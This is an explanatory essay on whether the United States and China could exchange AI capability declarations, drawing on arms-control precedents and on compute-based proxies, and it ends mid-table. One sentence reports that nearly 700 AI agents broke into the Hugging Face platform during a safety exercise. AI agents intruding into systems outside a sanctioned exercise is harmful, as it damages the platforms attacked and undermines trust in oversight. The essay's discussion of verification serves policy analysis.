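# What States Can Declare to Each Other About Their AI Capability

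## How states count weapons, and what AI capability consists of

In arms control, a declaration is a statement by one state to another about its own holdings, sites, capabilities or conduct. Governments that fear each other have exchanged declarations about troops, tanks and missiles for about half a century, mostly so that neither side has to plan against its worst guess. The United States and China now have similar worries about each other's artificial intelligence, and they have begun to talk about it, but they exchange no figures. Military declarations are the natural precedent for anyone drafting an AI declaration or judging another state's, but they depend on what tanks and launchers are like, and a trained AI model differs from these in ways that matter for counting.

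### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as exchanging information, that lowers suspicion between states without limiting what they may own. An early European set dates from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which thirty-five states agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. Notice matters because an exercise near a border looks a lot like the start of an invasion, and a general who gets no warning may treat it as one.

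A limit caps what a state may have. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, allowed each Cold War bloc 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals. Verification means checking whether a declared figure is accurate or a promised limit is being kept. Inspectors can do this on site, or a state can use its own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. If a government told its neighbour that it had 900 tanks but accepted no limit and allowed no inspections, that would still be a confidence-building measure, though a weak one. In practice, states usually combine confidence-building measures, limits and verification.

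### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is an agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and its current version dates from 2011. It is politically binding but is not a treaty. It centres on a data exchange, in which states regularly give each other agreed figures about their forces or facilities.

By 15 December each year, every state gives the others a list of its land and land-based air forces in the zone, valid for the following 1 January. The list follows the chain of command down to the brigade or regiment. For each combat unit at that level, the state gives the unit's name, the formation above it, the peacetime location of its headquarters, its authorised peacetime personnel strength, and the number of each type of major weapon it holds. For land forces, these weapons include battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, helicopters, and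 artillery of 100 millimetres calibre and above. For air units, they are combat aircraft. States also supply photographs and technical data for each type so that other states know what the name refers to.

An entry might therefore describe a mechanised brigade with its headquarters in a named town, 3,200 people, 31 tanks of one model and 90 infantry fighting vehicles of another. A neighbouring state can compare this year's listing with last year's, see that a second tank battalion has appeared 400 kilometres further west, and ask about it.

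The Vienna Document does not stop a state from doubling its tanks, but it does require the state to accept up to three inspections of areas on its territory each year. The state must also accept one evaluation visit a year for every sixty units it has listed, with a maximum of fifteen visits to those units. States also exchange information on doctrine and defence planning. Russia stopped handing over its annual figures in 2023, and the agreement gives the other states no way to make it resume.

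### New START

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side to deploy at most 1,550 warheads on at most 700 missiles and heavy bombers. Each could own at most 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not deployed. The data exchange let each side check that the other was keeping to these limits.

Each government gave the other a database of its land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles, heavy bombers and launchers, sorted by type and by base, with the number of warheads on the deployed missiles. They exchanged new figures every six months. In between, they notified each other, usually within five days, when a missile or bomber moved to another base or left service. Every missile and bomber had an identifying number, so the database kept a running record of each one.

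Inspectors then checked a sample of the declared data. Each side could carry out eighteen inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried, the inspectors picked a missile, and the hosts opened it enough for them to count. By the US State Department's tally, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. In the last totals that both sides supplied, for 1 September 2022, the United States declared 1,420 warheads on 659 missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the cap, on 540.

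The arrangement broke down in stages. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia sent no figures that March. The United States then withheld its own figures, and in June it stopped sending notifications. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but for the treaty's last three years neither had data from the other to support that promise.

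New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its numerical limits for one more year if Washington did the same, but this would not have brought the inspectors back. Six months after the expiry, the Russian daily Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had declined, preferring a "better" agreement that included China, and that the two sides were not talking. In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the lack of any legal framework "extremely dangerous", according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which relayed the Russian state broadcaster RT. According to the same article, President Emmanuel Macron had announced in March that France would no longer publish the size of its nuclear arsenal.

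On 19 November, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the text published by the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They set no limits and agreed to no exchange of data. So those who propose New START as the model for AI are pointing to a treaty that no longer operates.

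### Why a tank is worth counting

The two exchanges differ a good deal, but both rely on four properties of the things in the lists.

Tanks are separate objects, each in one place at a time, so two inspectors in the same depot will reach the same total, and a general who gives a tank to one regiment takes it from another. Factories also need months to build enough tanks or missiles to change a balance of forces, so a figure dated 1 January is still roughly right in June, and New START's parties could manage with two sets of totals a year.

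Satellites can photograph missile silos, bombers on an airfield and submarines in port, and the parties to New START promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what they could otherwise photograph. A state that left a whole missile base out of its database would have run a serious risk of discovery.

The fourth property is a fairly stable military value. A given model of tank can do about the same things in December as in January, so a count by type gives a planner some idea of combat power. That value does change as crews train, engineers fit new sights, and cheap drones make tanks easier to destroy, but the changes are mostly gradual, and a rival can watch many of them happen.

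Weapons that lack one of the properties have always caused trouble. Satellites cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, so New START let inspectors look inside. For bombers, the treaty counted each one as a single warhead, whatever it could carry. States can work around one missing property if they are willing to admit inspectors or accept a crude rule, but it is harder to see what they would do with something that lacks all four.

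### What makes up the power of an AI system

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, thousands of chips process enormous quantities of data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file, which an operator can copy like any other.

Compute means computing power, and people use the word in two senses. As a total it is the number of arithmetic operations that some job took, measured in FLOP. As a rate it is the number that a machine can do each second, measured in FLOP per second. The H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia brought out in 2022, manages roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the low precision that AI work uses. Because states and companies own many kinds of chip, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number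 of H100s that would have the same computing rate. The two senses connect by simple multiplication. Ten thousand H100s running flat out for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would do

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8.64 million ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Real training runs get only a part of this, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Inference is running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Each answer takes some compute, so the number of copies a state can run at once depends on how many chips it has for inference.

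A language model by itself only turns input into output. Engineers make it do long jobs by surrounding it with scaffolding, also called a harness, which consists of tools, memory and control software. With a web browser, a place to run code and a loop that feeds each result back in, the same weights can work through a task for hours. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model can give, for instance by trying many instructions, allowing more attempts or training it a little on the kind of task in question. Two teams can test identical weights and report different scores because one put more effort into elicitation.

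Both of these continue after a model's release. Gains made after release are called post-deployment improvements, and they can come from better scaffolding, further training of the existing weights (fine-tuning) or more inference compute spent on each problem. They complicate any promise that refers to a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability at which a developer or state accepts extra duties. A model can be below the threshold when it is tested and above it some months later, without anyone having trained a new model.

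### One copied file

Suppose an invented state, Arvon, declares to its rival Belmark on 1 January that it has one advanced model, kept at a single data centre. The model's weights are two trillion numbers of one byte each, so the file is two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. On 3 February a technician sends a copy to an ordinary commercial data centre in another province. The transfer takes about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second.

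Whether Arvon now has one model or two depends on how one defines a model, and the answer hardly matters, because a busy data centre loads the same weights onto many groups of chips at once. The file is not a separate object in the way a tank is. Training the original took Arvon four months, but copying it took less than an hour, and a third copy would take no longer. Belmark's satellite photographs of the commercial data centre show the same roof and cooling units as the week before.

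Then in March Arvon's engineers spend ten days training the second copy on examples of breaking into computer networks and give it better tools. On a set of 100 intrusion tasks, the original solved 12 and the altered copy solves 51. The change is like increasing a tank's firepower about fourfold without altering its outward appearance.

Arvon's declaration was accurate in January, but by April it gives Belmark almost no information about what Belmark fears. On the Vienna Document's schedule, Belmark would wait until December for the next one.

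The example leaves out that a file does nothing until somebody runs it. Running a thousand copies at once takes roughly a thousand times as many chips as running one, and chips are separate objects that factories take a long time to make. This is why there is interest in hardware as a proxy, something countable that a state declares in place of the capability its rival fears. Hardware may not be a good proxy, though, because Arvon's ten days in March would hardly show up in a count of chips.

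### Where the United States and China stand

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during their regular trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington within days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" among the visit's results, using President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), has the same content but uses the term "AI". The two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

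Both steps fit the definition of a confidence-building measure because they may lower suspicion and don't limit anyone. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, described the dialogue in those terms. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know quickly whether anyone in Washington had ordered it, and could use the incident channel to ask.

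How the channel would work is much less clear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was not settled which kinds of incident would justify using it or what a notification would contain. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Any future declaration would also depend on the first condition. A defence ministry knows how many tanks it has, but the leading American models belong to private companies, so the US government can declare only what it has found out from them.

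Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. Comparing test methods would be useful groundwork, because governments that measure differently can learn little from each other's scores, but it would not require them to share those scores.

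Neither government has committed to giving the other a chip count, a list of data centres, a test result or notice that a model has crossed a threshold. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Exchanging figures, as states did under the Vienna Document, would require less than a treaty, but the two governments would first have to agree on what to count.

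## When a declaration reassures a rival

A declaration reassures a rival if the rival has less to fear after reading and checking it than before. Whether that happens depends on four conditions, which apply to declarations about chips and test results as much as to declarations about tanks.

The declaration has to address what the rival fears. If Belmark worries that Arvon's models can break into its power grid, an accurate count of Arvon's computer scientists is of little use. The content must also be hard to fake or open to checking, because Arvon wants to look harmless whether or not it is. The declaration must cover everything dangerous, since a true list of nine laboratories is no help if a tenth does the intrusion work. Finally, declaring must not harm Arvon, because a government that expects to lose by it will refuse, write something vague, or stop after a year or two.

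The conditions often conflict. A list of data centres with coordinates is easy to check, but a rival could also use it as a list of targets.

### Cheap talk and checks

Political scientists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. James Fearon used the idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to help explain why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Each state knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and each can gain by misstating them, so ordinary diplomatic talk doesn't resolve their disagreement. Secret weapons programmes raise a similar problem. A state that has one will deny it, and so will a state that has none, so a rival can't tell them apart by their denials.

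Suppose Belmark thinks there is a 20% chance that Arvon has a hidden programme. Out of 100 states that look just like Arvon to Belmark, 20 would have a hidden programme and 80 would not. All 100 would deny having one if asked, so Arvon's denial leaves Belmark's estimate at 20%.

Now add a check that catches half of all cheats and never accuses an honest state. It exposes 10 of the 20. Ninety states pass, 10 of them cheats, so a state that denies and passes has a 10 in 90 chance of cheating, about 11%. A check that catches nine cheats in ten exposes 18. Then 82 states pass, two of them cheats, and the odds fall to about 2%. In general, if the starting odds are *p* and the check catches a share *d* of cheats, a clean result leaves

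*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

A rival's initial suspicion matters a lot. If it starts at 50%, it is still 33% after the weaker check and 9% after the stronger one, so an inspection that satisfies one government may not satisfy a more suspicious one.

If the weaker check also flagged one honest state in ten, Belmark would see 18 alarms, eight of them false. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analysed monitoring that can miss a cheat but never accuses an honest state. But they noted that agreements become harder to sustain as false alarms grow more likely, because a state may be punished even if it kept its word.

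For AI, the value of *d* is mostly unknown. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that lying is easier when a technology gives little evidence of what its owner plans, and that without tests states could bluff about their AI in either direction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate for themselves, and that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI in advance. A cautious rival will therefore treat a statement about what a model can do much like a bare denial, unless it can test the model itself or trusts whoever did.

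### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything is true, and a complete one, which leaves out nothing the state should have declared.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost every state without nuclear weapons promised never to make them. Each declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the accounts. Much of the work of checking that a declaration is correct is bookkeeping. If a plant began the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 120 and shipped 90, the inspectors should find 530. If they find 515, the operators must explain the missing 15. Inspectors also compare buildings with the declared plans and keep the sites under surveillance between visits.

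Completeness is harder to check, because inspectors can't measure what is in a building the state hasn't declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb while it was under inspection. Governments responded with agreements called Additional Protocols, which oblige states to declare certain non-nuclear facilities as well and make it politically much easier for inspectors to visit a suspicious site. Tips about these sites often come from national intelligence agencies. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system, though a programme that nobody has found would not appear in the record.

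The worked example shows how an incomplete declaration can make even very good inspections much less reassuring. Suppose inspectors catch 99% of any cheating at declared sites, but nine in ten cheats hide their work somewhere else. The inspectors then catch only about 10% of all cheats, and Belmark's odds fall only from 20% to about 18%. Soviet declarations about biology were similarly incomplete, leaving out a large weapons programme. For AI hardware, the corresponding figure is the chance that a search would find an undeclared data centre.

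### The troop count in Vienna

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated for more than fifteen years and exchanged figures, but trusted each other no more as a result. The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973. Their official aim was to cut the armies facing each other in the two Germanies, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

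NATO proposed that each side come down to about 700,000 ground troops. According to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981), NATO put the Warsaw Pact's ground forces in the area at 925,000 and its own at 777,000. On those figures, the Pact would have to withdraw or disband 225,000 soldiers and NATO 77,000. The Eastern delegations replied that the two sides were already about equal and should both cut by the same percentage, roughly 17%. For more than two years they gave no numbers of their own.

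In June 1976 the Warsaw Pact finally declared its ground forces, at 805,000 troops. NATO's estimate for the same date was more than 150,000 higher. That December, NATO said that the Pact's ground armies outnumbered its own by more than 150,000, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned*. The disputed soldiers therefore made up roughly the whole Eastern lead, and if they didn't exist, NATO had little reason to demand unequal cuts.

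Until the East gave an official figure in June 1976, Western officials could attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of counting someone else's army. Now they had an Eastern figure that they thought was false. Eastern negotiators called the discrepancy a bogus issue that NATO was using to delay serious talks. Different definitions may explain part of it, since armies can disagree about whether to count soldiers who build roads, for example. But the two sides had not agreed to any inspections that could have settled the matter. Bluth, a scholar of international relations who used newly opened archives, found that the Eastern governments were trying to preserve their military advantages while limiting West German forces. This gives some support to NATO's suspicions but doesn't prove that the figure was a lie.

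The gap then prevented agreement on other points. In June 1978 the Eastern side accepted the ceiling of 700,000, on condition that NATO accept the Eastern count. In December 1979 NATO proposed a smaller first reduction of 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet soldiers, which required agreement only on the number of American and Soviet troops. The Eastern side countered with a reduction of 20,000 Soviet soldiers and later proposed a freeze based on the figures already presented. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

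Even an agreed troop total might not have reassured NATO much. Troop numbers were the principal "currency" of the talks, according to a paper in the CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks*, but NATO's delegates had complained from the start about the Pact's concentration of tanks. They had also complained about geography, because Soviet units sent home could drive back while American ones would have to cross an ocean. *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (Bowman 1985), a study by a US Air Force officer, argued that manpower was not the main cause of instability and that a treaty on the terms under discussion would have left NATO worse off.

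On 30 January 1989, days before the talks closed, the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures on its forces for the first time. Its defence ministers claimed the figures showed "rough parity", the Los Angeles Times reported in *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. American officials still welcomed the figures as "in the right ballpark", according to the newspaper's *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*, partly because the Pact conceded a large lead in land equipment.

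An admission like this can reassure a rival without an inspector, because a deceptive state would be unlikely to make it. If, of the 100 states in the earlier example, all 80 honest ones would publish an embarrassing figure but only 5 of the 20 cheats would, then the chance that a state which publishes is cheating would be 5 in 85, or about 6%, down from 20%. Passing a check that catches three cheats in four would lower the chance by the same amount.

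### What a check gives away

An inspector who counts missiles also learns where the guards stand and which hangars are empty. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security and consider it the main reason arms control is rare.

Their model has two states. One may arm in secret, and the other watches and can respond by arming or attacking. The two can also strike a deal, in which the first state holds back and gets better terms in return. Leaving out the small discount for waiting one period, the first state keeps the deal if

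[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is what the state loses if the deal ends, *G* is how much more it values getting new weapons than being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented values, that *S* is 10, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and λ is 0.2. The right-hand side is then 7, and the deal holds if the watcher's chance of noticing is at least 63%. If secret efforts succeed faster and λ is 0.25, that chance must be at least 87%. This is a problem for AI, where work can move quickly. Arvon's engineers transformed a model in ten days.

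An arms deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating. But if monitoring reveals too much, the state doing it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the deal. No deal is possible when the minimum needed is more than the maximum that is safe. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a level that worked, however tempting it was to cheat. Their model covers deals that limit arms. A state that declares its holdings and gets no limit in return has less to gain, so it will probably accept less exposure.

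Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to organise Saddam Hussein's overthrow, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. Inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

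A rival can read too much into a refused inspection. Suppose 20 of 100 states are cheating. All 20 refuse an inspection, and 60 of the 80 honest states also refuse because they fear for their leaders' lives. A refusal then raises the probability that a state is cheating only from 20% to 25%.

Governments can soften the trade-off, however, by changing how they check, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is good evidence of this. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing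 missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Inspectors also had a neutron detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, Soviet missiles that Fujimoto and Benz describe as identical from the outside.

Political change mattered as well as better instruments. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, and his government decided that its generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power. Jane Vaynman has since given domestic change more weight. According to New Books Network's summary, her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

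An AI declaration might use the same approach as the missile sensor. Shoker and colleagues suggest exchanging test results, which can show what a model does with less risk of revealing how its developers built it. Coe and Vaynman mention a neutral third party that reports only whether a state has complied. This works only if both sides trust the third party, and Iraq had reason not to trust one.

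### When civilian and military uses look alike

An AI model built to write commercial software may also be able to find holes in an enemy's networks, even if its developers didn't intend it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how this overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control by sorting 24 military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy rely on the technology.

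If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, a rival has to inspect closely to catch a violation. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes much else. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone and place five technologies in it: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Among these, states reached an agreement only on biological weapons, and it had serious verification problems.

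The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons against satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

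Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". AI was not among their 24 technologies, though, so this is a projection from five cases that they classified themselves. A technology's position can also change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. A few years later the missiles were in silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for that agreement, whereas Vaynman and Volpe say satellites had little to do with it.

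Nuclear power is the best argument against Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet nearly every state without the bomb lets inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is that nuclear plants are barely integrated with the rest of the economy and the army, so an inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about the country's tanks. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

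This suggests that states could look for a part of AI that is similarly separable from the rest. Nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium, the hardest ingredients of a bomb to get, and don't cover most of physics. Baker proposes similar checks on large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips, using mechanisms built into the chips. He argues that suitable preparation would reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear negotiators have handled before. He says this depends on methods of inspecting chips without exposing their users' secrets, which still needed research when he wrote. Data centres also do work for banks and hospitals, so they are less isolated than reactors.

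Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour where they cannot limit capabilities, although a rival can then respond only after the damage is done. Their results concern agreements that restrict weapons. A declaration that restricts nothing can be useful with less certainty than those agreements need, as long as the rival doesn't mistake it for proof.

### True declarations that alarm

A declaration may be correct and complete and still leave a rival more frightened. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will already have published any fact that helps it. If so, most of the facts still secret would provoke a rival or expose a weakness, and a complete declaration has to include them.

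Suppose Belmark's best guess is that Arvon has 30,000 advanced AI chips, and Arvon proves that it has 50,000. If Belmark had been planning for a worst case of 100,000, it can relax a little. But if it had been planning for a worst case of 40,000, it now has a reason to build up. Arvon can't easily predict which reaction it will get, because states don't usually publish their estimates of one another.

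Weakness can be as awkward to reveal as strength. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections as part of a general disarmament agreement. The Admiralty admitted privately that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had also guaranteed France against German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing in the guarantee if it saw what the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

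A rival may not believe a true declaration. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, largely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. Iraq had hidden such work well before, so the lack of direct evidence didn't surprise them. In terms of the worked example, they assumed that a check would catch almost no cheats, which makes a clean result barely more reassuring than a denial.

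A truthful count can also clash with a state's own earlier figures. When NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990, the Soviet Union supplied data that differed sharply from its previous figures. American officials put the discrepancy at between 20,000 and 40,000 items, including at least 6,000 tanks, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and it threatened the treaty's ratification. Soviet diplomats said their army had withdrawn the equipment from Central and Eastern Europe during the negotiations. If so, the new count may well have been honest, but thousands of tanks still existed elsewhere. If Moscow had sent a notice each time it moved equipment, as the United States and Russia later did for missiles under New START, Washington would have had the explanation before it saw the discrepancy.

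## How far computing power predicts what AI can do

A count of a state's chips predicts fairly well how much AI the state can run, but it is a poor guide to how good that AI is.

### The case for counting chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for basing verification on computing power. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, needs a great deal of it, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The hardware fills large data centres, which outsiders can detect more easily than data or algorithms. Suppliers can withhold chips, unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips also have measurable properties, such as speed and memory. Finally, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so only a few companies would have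 to cooperate.

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000. At that price, 10,000 would cost about $300 million. These researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Scher and colleagues propose an international halt to work on superintelligent AI, which would depend on tracking chips. The researchers have strong reason to want hardware to be a good proxy for AI capability, so their doubts about it, described below, carry more weight.

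The UN board says a developer can get around a chip count by renting computing capacity in another country. An accurate list of the chips on Arvon's territory would then leave out those Arvon uses abroad.

There is statistical support for the proxy too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models on 38 standard tests, into a single capability scale. When a developer trains several models by the same recipe, their scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

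*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *C* is capability, *F* is training compute in FLOP, *k* is how strongly capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimate *k* at 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to *C*. The best models have been gaining about 0.55 a year, so a tenfold increase in compute equals roughly eight months of progress, and a doubling equals about ten weeks.

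This means that a 10% error in a declared chip count hardly matters compared with the declaration being a year out of date. The estimate of *k* is shaky because it comes from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. It ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across those generations, so a tenfold increase in computing power might equal anywhere from six to ten months of progress. A single score also hides differences between kinds of skill. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that involved images, and a rival worried about network intrusion would care much more about the coding result.

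### A better model from a smaller run

A chip count helps estimate *F* but not *b*, and much of the recent improvement in AI has come from *b*. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was better than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's compute figures are estimates.

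On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With *k* at 0.168, compute alone could account for that gap only if OpenAI had used about 28 times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.5, and it probably used less.

Better training methods can let a developer get the same performance with much less computing power. Training has two phases. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen tasks. Until 2024 they typically used a hundred times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers found ways of training models to reason at length before answering, which made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending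 $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

GPT-5 is a striking case, but there are others. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

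But Epoch AI's comparison covers only final training runs, and developers also use compute for experiments. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. If OpenAI had been a state, its declared largest training run would have shrunk between the two models, while its declared chip count would very likely have grown. Both declarations could have been accurate, but the chip count would have been the better guide to future capability.

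Training compute is also hard to define. A developer can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. Two states acting in good faith could answer this differently in their declarations.

### How fast the same chips get better

Researchers call a rise in *b* algorithmic progress, although better data accounts for part of it. They usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. Published estimates range from about 3 to about 60, largely because they measure different things.

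The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper that covers 2012 to 2023. It measures how much less data and how much smaller a model developers needed to predict text equally well. It is limited to pre-training, so it misses the post-training methods behind GPT-5. Ho and colleagues held *k* fixed and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, which gives a figure of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6. Their estimates range from 1 to 50, depending on which Llama generation they used for *k*. On their central estimate, a developer that never added chips to its training runs would still gain about 0.3 a year, over half of the usual 0.55.

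The highest estimates describe catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to match a level of ability that another developer has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identified the model from 2023 to 2025 with the least training compute at each level of ability and measured how fast that minimum dropped. The median drop across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know that level can be reached and can often learn from the leader's model.

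Suppose Arvon declares that its largest training run used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and keeps to that size for two years. If efficiency triples each year, a run of that size at the end of the two years is equivalent to 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the old efficiency. If efficiency grows 6 times a year, it is equivalent to 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The catch-up rates apply to a follower that wants to match, two years late, what Arvon did with its original run, and not to Arvon itself if it is at the frontier.

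| Yearly factor | What it measures | Value of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run two years on | Compute to match the old run two years on |
|---|---|---|---|
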